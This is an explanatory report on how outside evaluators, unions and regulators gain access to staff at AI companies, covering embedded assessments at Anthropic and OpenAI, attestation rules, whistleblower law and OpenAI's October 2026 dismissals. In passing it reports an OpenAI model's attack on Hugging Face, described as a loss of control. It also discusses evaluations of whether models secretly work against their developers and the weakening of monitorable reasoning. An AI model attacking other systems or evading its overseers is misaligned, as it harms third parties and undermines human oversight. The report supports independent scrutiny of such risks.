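The right applies to employers with at least 21 workers, counting those of associated companies. A union can use it to meet, support, represent, recruit or organise workers, or to help with collective bargaining, but not to organise a strike. The union doesn't need to have members at the company or evidence that anyone there wants a union.

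Suppose an independent union emails an AI company's London office on Monday 2 November 2026.

1. The company has 15 working days to respond, until about 23 November. The time runs from the day the union makes the request, not the day it reaches the right department, according to Mondaq's *Final Code Of Practice On New Union Right To Access Workplaces Published* (2026). If the company publishes no address for such requests, the union can use any general one. A company that left the email unread, as Services Australia did with OpenAI's, would be using up its own time.
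2. If the company doesn't accept the request in full, the two sides have 25 working days after its response to negotiate. If it responded on the last day, they would have until about 30 December.
3. If they can't agree, either side can take the matter to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that settles disputes between unions and employers. The deadline is 55 working days from the original request, or about 21 January 2027. The committee can extend this to 70 working days.
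4. The committee decides whether the union gets access and on what terms. It starts from a presumption that the union should.

The final step is almost the reverse of *Lechmere*, which requires a union in the United States to prove that it can't reach employees by other means. In Britain, an employer that wants to keep a union out must explain why access would unreasonably interfere with its business or require it to take unreasonable steps. Even then, the committee is more likely to change the terms than to refuse access completely.

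The government's Code of Practice contains model terms that the committee will tend to favour. They allow access up to once a week, with five working days' notice of the first visit and two of each later one, and reasonable use of the employer's rooms, according to Mondaq's *Trade Union Reforms*. Meetings must be private. Managers shouldn't attend, record or monitor them without the union's invitation, according to VWV's *Employers Face New Trade Union Access Rights From October* (2026). Under these terms, Lechmere's union could have met employees inside the shop every week and would not have had to copy down their number plates to reach them.

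Access can also be digital. The TUC, the federation to which most British unions belong, expects access to include communicating with workers through workplace systems if the employer agrees or the committee orders it. An employer may have to pass on a union's information or host online meetings, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Trade union right to access workplaces*, which describes the draft Code from spring 2026. Under that draft, the union couldn't email workers directly without their consent. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, advised employers in July that, apart from certain exemptions, they would have very little scope to refuse a particular message. A British AI company might therefore have to circulate an outside union's message on its internal systems, whereas an American one can forbid employees to use its systems for union business.

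An employer that breaks an access agreement can face a large penalty. Mondaq's *Government Publishes Updated Code Of Practice On Right Of Trade Unions* describes an employer that agrees to weekly visits, loses a first complaint and then blocks the union three weeks in a row. The union can complain about each blocked visit separately, with maximum penalties of £75,000, £150,000 and £500,000, or £725,000 in total. A large AI company could afford that, but the penalties might hurt its reputation with staff.

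The committee will refuse access that risks compromising national security or a criminal investigation. An AI company might argue that visitors could help someone steal a model that foreign governments want. That would be a good reason to keep visitors away from the servers and the staff who work on them, but a weak reason to refuse a meeting online or in an ordinary conference room. The committee can also reasonably refuse access in some other cases, such as when the company already recognises another union for some of the workers concerned.

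The new right belongs only to independent trade unions. ControlAI couldn't use it, and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could do so only by becoming such a union or working through one. The right also doesn't entitle a union to inspect records or interview staff about models. But if the engineer worked in London, she could go to a private meeting in her own building and ask an official who doesn't depend on her employer what protection she would have if she reported the missing test. If the company had agreed to hold the meeting in working hours, it would have to pay her for the time.

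From 1 January 2027, employers must also give workers a written statement of their right to join a union and remind them of it every year. The statement must mention any union that has an access agreement with the company. Existing staff must receive it by 5 April. The government plans to review the access rules within six months of introducing them and to consult on changes in early spring.

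## What access outside evaluators have to company staff

Outside evaluators want access to a company's staff to get information from them. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let a group of evaluators talk to its staff much as colleagues do. A month later, OpenAI gave other evaluators access mainly to staff it had approved. Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms with them.

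The missing test shows why evaluators need access to people as well as documents. An evaluator who finds an empty field in the test records can't tell whether the company skipped the test, filed the result elsewhere or decided an older result would do. The engineer could probably rule out one or two of these in a minute. She might also mention something nobody wrote down, such as a manager's suggestion that the test could wait until after the launch. Without her, the evaluator can ask only for documents it already suspects exist. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

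Evaluators can also have more documents than they can review themselves. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). An employee who knows a system can direct evaluators to the records that matter.

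Employees can be mistaken, so a careful evaluator checks what they say against records. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Researchers have not measured how much staff interviews add to an audit, so the case for them relies on experience and common sense. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested what auditors gain from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions or using more computing power, but not from talking to staff. Seeing inside the model helped a lot in detecting falsified answers but less in checking whether it treated two groups equally.

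### Briefings, messages, interviews and approaches

When a company briefs an outside evaluator, it picks the speaker. The head of testing, for example, would know far more about the company's methods than an individual engineer, but he would also choose what to cover. If he had decided to skip a test, he would have a reason not to mention it.

Open messaging gives evaluators access to the channels that staff use for work. They can send a quick question to whoever knows the answer and read what employees tell one another outside formal briefings. Those channels also contain trade secrets and personal matters unrelated to safety. Staff who know that outsiders are reading might move their franker remarks elsewhere, which could make the access less useful over time.

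In a private interview, the evaluator chooses an employee and talks to her without a manager present. The engineer could describe the missing test without worrying about her manager's reaction in the room, but she wouldn't be anonymous. If the evaluator interviewed four people on Tuesday and asked for the result of one obscure test on Wednesday, her managers might guess who had mentioned it.

An employee can also approach an evaluator unasked, and this is the only one of these contacts that works like a reporting channel. It matters most for someone like the engineer, because the evaluator may not know that she exists or that she found something.

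*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels as possible forms of access to personnel. A company can offer some of these and refuse others, so an outsider learns very little from the phrase "access to staff".

### The first visits

In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic examining some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents.

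From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both were escorted on site and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. Escorts help prevent theft, but they also make it harder for a nervous employee to start a conversation with an evaluator.

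The other visitors investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI initially gave two METR employees and one Redwood researcher two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Goyal and colleagues note that the visitors had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. Charnock and colleagues add that the visitors could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

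Six days is short for an investigation of this kind. In July METR had proposed that independent investigators of such incidents should be able to interview staff, run the models involved and read complete transcripts. The Decoder reported that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months. Three people working for six days do 18 days of work, slightly more than one person does in three working weeks. METR had spent about that much time at Anthropic examining part of the company's monitoring, when nothing had gone wrong.

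The visitors to OpenAI also had limited control over what they published. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. For the monitoring review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed something for security, such as a password, or to avoid embarrassment, such as an engineer's remark.

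### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

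- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
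- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access resembling an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If the engineer worked at Anthropic, she could presumably message one of the six and ask whether the missing test worried them too.

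She would be less safe than the invitation suggests, because Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code doesn't cover reports to outsiders such as METR's researchers. If a manager punished her for talking to METR, she would have to rely mainly on Anthropic's promises. She could protect herself better by also reporting the missing test internally or to the Attorney General.

The day before the announcement, METR had asked for more access, proposing that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. In its account of the agreement, CNA doesn't say whether Anthropic accepted this or whether a manager may attend conversations. Managers would normally be absent if staff talk to METR as colleagues, but an employee with something awkward to disclose would want a written guarantee of that.

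Some information remains off limits, including customer data, model architecture and anything covered by legal privilege. The privilege exclusion could matter a lot to someone who has already reported a concern. If Anthropic's lawyers had investigated the missing test, the company might claim privilege over their findings, and METR would have to work out what happened without those findings.

### Trade secrets and redactions

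Before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings could expose trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder for people to read, both evaluators and competitors would want to know about it.

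Conversations are harder to control than documents because anyone can let something slip. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model it studies a codename, such as "playful-panda", and uses it even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to. It also keeps a separate copy of its testing code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. But no outside organisation can promise perfect security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems. It believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

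Anthropic can require METR to redact information only in narrowly defined categories, and it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. It had previously reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the company's own report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the five redactions were labelled as protecting intellectual property, but METR (2026) found that one of those four contained other commercially sensitive information. It concluded that revealing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

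Readers couldn't see the redacted text, but an evaluator from outside Anthropic had read it and told them whether they were missing much. This is a good use of an outside evaluator, but it only works if the evaluator can mention redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needed. These resources included "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", according to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

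Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes at length. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to and can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

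OpenAI employees who aren't on the approved list may approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule largely defeats the purpose of an unsolicited approach. Employees who trust their managers can already go to them, so the channel matters mainly to those who don't, and they would learn that Apollo has to involve the company before hearing them out. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, which helps if the evaluator already knows whom to ask for.

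METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run. The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

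Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the evaluations that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training. It can speak to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Of the four evaluators, Transluce seems the most likely to notice a missing test, because it has been asked to assess coverage. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The engineer's colleagues are using such a model, so Transluce might find the gap and be unable to tell the public.

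Goodfire studies what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, and it will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help fix problems. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well improve safety, but it looks more like consultancy than independent evaluation.

| | Team and length | Staff it may talk to | What it may publish | What the company may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
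| METR at Anthropic | Six people, intended to be ongoing | Staff generally, as colleagues would | Its own findings, without approval | Narrow categories; METR may dispute redactions in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Staff OpenAI selects; others once OpenAI is involved | Two reports, with limits on using what staff tell it | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
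| METR at OpenAI | One training run at first | Depends on the access agreed | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers approved in advance | Nothing about internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Length unspecified | Unspecified | Lessons and findings as work proceeds | Confidential information |

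Von Arx thought only two of the four evaluators would really be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none of them can use OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Neither her account nor the terms Apollo published make clear whether OpenAI's managers may sit in on an approved conversation. Even if managers stay away, an employee OpenAI selected knows the company can trace remarks to a short list of people.

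Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for two of the outside researchers on the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his criticism because they require permission to talk to staff, which few employees need. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

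OpenAI has improved its publication terms more than its terms for talking to staff. In 2025 its standard contract required evaluators to get written approval before publishing (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). The contract's own terms were confidential, as was any non-public information about the company that an evaluator obtained through its work. In June 2026 METR still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post about a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redactions affected its conclusions.

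### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to press for awkward interviews. OpenAI chose all four organisations and, according to Mother Jones, in many cases approves the individual members of their teams. In 2025 it offered to pay every outside assessor, though some declined and no payment depended on the results.

Evaluators can have commercial ties to AI companies other than fees. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company. However, it also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Apollo could therefore benefit from a good relationship with a large AI company, or from finding that the company's own monitoring is weak. There is no evidence that either incentive has influenced its work. In another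 case, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out, for example, owning its shares or receiving its funding. METR probably risks less than most evaluators if it offends a developer, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't do its work without access, so a company can influence an evaluator without paying it.

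### OpenAI's attestation rule

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose OpenAI has authorized the engineer to speak to Apollo, and she tells its researchers that one of the promised tests has no result. Apollo asks for the test records. If OpenAI provides them and they confirm that the result is missing, Apollo has established the finding itself and can publish it, subject to redactions. If OpenAI withholds the records for security reasons, Apollo needs an attestation from OpenAI, which can confirm her account, give a different one or refuse.

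Suppose she adds that a manager told her in a corridor to forget about the test until after the launch. No document records this. Apollo could ask the manager, but he has good reason to deny it. It isn't clear whether Apollo could treat a second employee's account as independent proof, because that too would come from a conversation with staff. The public will probably never read about it unless OpenAI formally confirms that its manager tried to suppress a concern.

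The rule has decent reasons behind it. The engineer could be wrong about the missing result. People speak loosely in conversation, and publishing a guess can make it look like a finding about the company. Staff may also talk more freely if they know their remarks won't appear in print. An attestation can be more useful to readers than an anonymous quotation because the company is accountable for it. OpenAI would also take a legal risk under SB 53 if it attested to something false about catastrophic risk.

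The main objection is that the rule gives OpenAI the most control over the evidence least likely to be in documents. Pressure from managers, doubts about a test and the real reason for a decision are often known to staff but not written down. According to thezvi, the three dismissed researchers argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Disclosing a refusal doesn't solve this, because readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but Apollo might not be able to tell them what.

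A request for an attestation could also expose the person who spoke. OpenAI would see the claim it was asked to confirm and would know which employees Apollo had met. If only two of them worked with those test records, the company could easily guess whom to blame. The rule may therefore discourage the frank conversations it is meant to allow.

Financial auditors have a similar procedure, but the penalty for refusing is stronger. They obtain written statements from a company's management about its accounts, though they must still look for other evidence. Under US auditing standards, an auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion if managers refuse to provide these statements, and investors would notice that immediately. Refusing Apollo leads only to a paragraph about limitations in a report that OpenAI's customers may never read.

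A simple change would address most of the reasons for the rule. Apollo could give OpenAI a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, to correct or answer an employee's claim. Apollo could then publish the claim without naming the employee, label it as unconfirmed and include OpenAI's reply. OpenAI could still redact genuine secrets, and would lose only the ability to keep a claim out of the report by declining to confirm it.

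### What evaluators and researchers propose

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They say the company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. Apollo's list of approved staff would fail this standard if OpenAI's own risk assessors can message anyone they like. METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer.

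They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions.

Their proposals would give evaluators a formal way to escalate concerns. A named senior employee would be accountable for responding to the findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would publish its plans for carrying out the recommendations. Eventually, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else had failed. CNA's account of Anthropic's agreement mentions no way to escalate concerns, and neither do the Apollo terms that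 thezvi quotes. An evaluator who learned that staff were using an untested model might have no formal way to reach the board, and a report published months later would be too late to stop them.

Some of the paper's suggestions for protecting trade secrets conflict with private interviews. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically away from work unrelated to the assessment, vetting them, and making them wait before they can join a rival. Vetting and waiting periods would protect secrets without having an escort sit in on interviews, so a company that wants its staff to speak freely should rely on those two measures as far as it can.

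*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) includes staff interviews in the access auditors should have. It ties the amount of access to four levels of assurance. At the first level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more non-public information and a broader look at how the company is run. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how. An auditor who meets only employees chosen by the company would struggle to get beyond the first level on any question about the company's conduct.

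Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit and industry jobs. The full report would go to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, even if the public saw only a redacted version. That would help with the engineer's problem, since directors could read an account too sensitive to publish. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, but the paper's rules on independence would also constrain them.

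In its more modest October proposal, METR asks for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Charnock and colleagues mention that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for their credibility.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom US regulators station at the largest banks, but those examiners have much greater powers. Under a federal statute, an examiner of a national bank may investigate all its affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The bank doesn't choose whom the examiner questions or negotiate the scope, and obstructing an examination can be a crime.

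Banks also get far more scrutiny. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasted this with large banks, which have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services and he cited no study, but it's hard to see how six people could follow everything that happens at Anthropic.

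Nuclear plant inspection is a closer model for conversations with staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and each plant must give them free office space. The commission's rules entitle inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have complied with security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

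The Commission's rules also let inspectors consult workers privately as far as they think necessary for a thorough inspection. The plant's representatives may accompany an inspector at other times. A worker may privately tell an inspector about any condition that she believes has led to a violation, whether or not the inspector asked, and federal law forbids the plant to punish her for doing so. If AI companies operated under such rules, the engineer could tell an inspector privately about the missing test.

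Inspectors can still fail to act on what they learn. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses there, but the Fed's review found that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. Bank examiners must also keep most of what they find confidential, so the public depends on the regulator to act. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but it can tell the public what it thinks.

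### Whether the law guarantees interviews

A law can require a company to hire an auditor without giving the auditor a right to interview specific employees. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The passages that Charnock and colleagues quote from the law don't mention interviews. An auditor could reasonably insist on some, because without asking the people responsible, it would be hard to check whether the company had followed its framework. But insisting would be much harder without a legal right to interviews, because the company could hire a different auditor the next year.

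California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an annual audit. Goyal and colleagues include California among the places with recent laws requiring audits or related assessments of AI. An engineer would benefit from such a law only if the auditor had to examine the company's conduct as well as its model, and could talk to her about that conduct.

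The proposed FRONTIER Act could also affect audits, since it would replace state frontier safety laws. If Congress overrode Illinois' annual audit requirement, evaluators would need an equivalent in the federal law. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills propose audit requirements for frontier AI companies. To help the engineer, such a bill would need to say whom evaluators can interview and whether the company may attend the interviews, and to protect staff from retaliation for their answers.

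The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI says its four agreements support that commitment. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator who was refused an interview could not enforce it in court.

In the EU, the AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over documents and models than over people. The Commission can demand information from a provider of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model and its source code. The Act doesn't expressly entitle those experts to interview employees of their choice. When the Commission demands information, the company's lawyers may supply it. The AI Act's Code of Practice also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators,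 but this requirement concerns evaluations of models. Under EU competition law, by contrast, Commission officials inspecting a company can ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents and can record the answers.

A lawsuit may give outsiders access to OpenAI's staff sooner than any audit law. California sued the company in November 2026, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can question OpenAI employees under oath before trial, including people OpenAI would never have chosen to brief an evaluator. But OpenAI's lawyers would be present, and the questions would mostly concern past harm.

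## Confidentiality rules and the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

An employee who talks to an outside evaluator may break a confidentiality agreement, and American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to people other than such evaluators. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after investigating their contact with an outside researcher. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and believe OpenAI dismissed them for pressing it on safety. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but they can work out how the law would treat each one.

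### What the agreements can forbid

A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing information that the company treats as confidential. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is true and based entirely on public information. Companies usually ask for a non-disparagement agreement when someone leaves, often in exchange for severance pay. The engineer's non-disclosure agreement would stop her from showing the test records to a friend, and a non-disparagement agreement would also stop her from publicly agreeing with a newspaper that called the company careless.

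Neither agreement can lawfully stop her from communicating with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with its staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened to discipline witnesses who discussed internal investigations without the legal department's permission, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the form had stopped from reporting. The SEC has since applied the rule to a privately held company, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't assume they are exempt while their shares are unlisted.

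The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of any law. They can also use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit if they file any document containing it under seal. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of an employee's confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it sues that employee for taking trade secrets.

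The immunity would cover the engineer if she sent the test records to the California Attorney General because she suspected a breach of SB 53, but not if she sent them to METR. It protects her only from lawsuits and prosecution, so she would need the whistleblower laws to keep her job.

Since 2022, California has also barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and the rule doesn't limit whom they can tell. Legislators mainly had harassment and discrimination in mind, and it is unclear whether skipping a safety test would count as such an act.

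### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements once went much further than protecting secrets. According to AIWI, departing employees who signed could never publicly criticise OpenAI, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing equity that had already vested. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. The public learned of them only in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and so was free to discuss them.

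Kokotajlo wrote on 11 May that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause, although Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had signed off on it. OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. More than 500 people may have signed such terms, but AIWI counts only five who have disclosed their release.

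In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegal, Press Herald (2024) reported. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. Such terms would plainly breach Rule 21F-17, even if OpenAI never took back any equity. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted.

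In a letter to Altman from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman, asking how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities.

Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI cites Future of Life Institute scores in which only Anthropic received full marks for stating explicitly that no such agreement can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

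These changes were voluntary. A company in California can still pay a departing engineer not to criticise it in a newspaper, as long as the agreement leaves her free to make protected disclosures and to reveal unlawful acts.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was not clear what information the two had supposedly leaked.

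Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises an account in which Aschenbrenner had also written a memo about OpenAI's security and refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. He believes OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking his security concerns to the board. That July, OpenAI told The New York Times that those concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

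If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo would have been a better basis for a legal claim than the document, because the law covers disclosures to people like directors. But before SB 53, he would have needed a reasonable belief that the memo revealed a violation of law, and weak security often doesn't break the law.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The two sides agree on a few basic facts. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on that inquiry. OpenAI dismissed all three on the same day, after an internal investigation.

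The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of that investigation, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. All three researchers had argued for preserving monitorability, the ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

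Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack. He denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

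California restricts employers' demands for personal messages, but employers can ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI's request was therefore probably lawful if the company had real grounds to suspect the three of misconduct.

The researchers have since given their version in posts and a public letter, and OpenAI has given its own in statements to KJZZ, the Journal and others.

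| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | No individual explanation in public |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | No individual explanation in public |
| Wang | OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email. She opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |
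| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| Confidential information | They never gave any to anyone outside the company | They broke clear policies more than once, and not only in their work with an evaluator |
| Motive | OpenAI wanted to punish safety advocacy or work with outsiders | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

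On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve monitorability, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while Korbak was working on it. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

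OpenAI replied the next day. Its statement, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

Other details come from press reports that outsiders can't check. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the scope of METR's inquiry had caused friction inside OpenAI. The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Nothing published identifies either employee as one of the three researchers.

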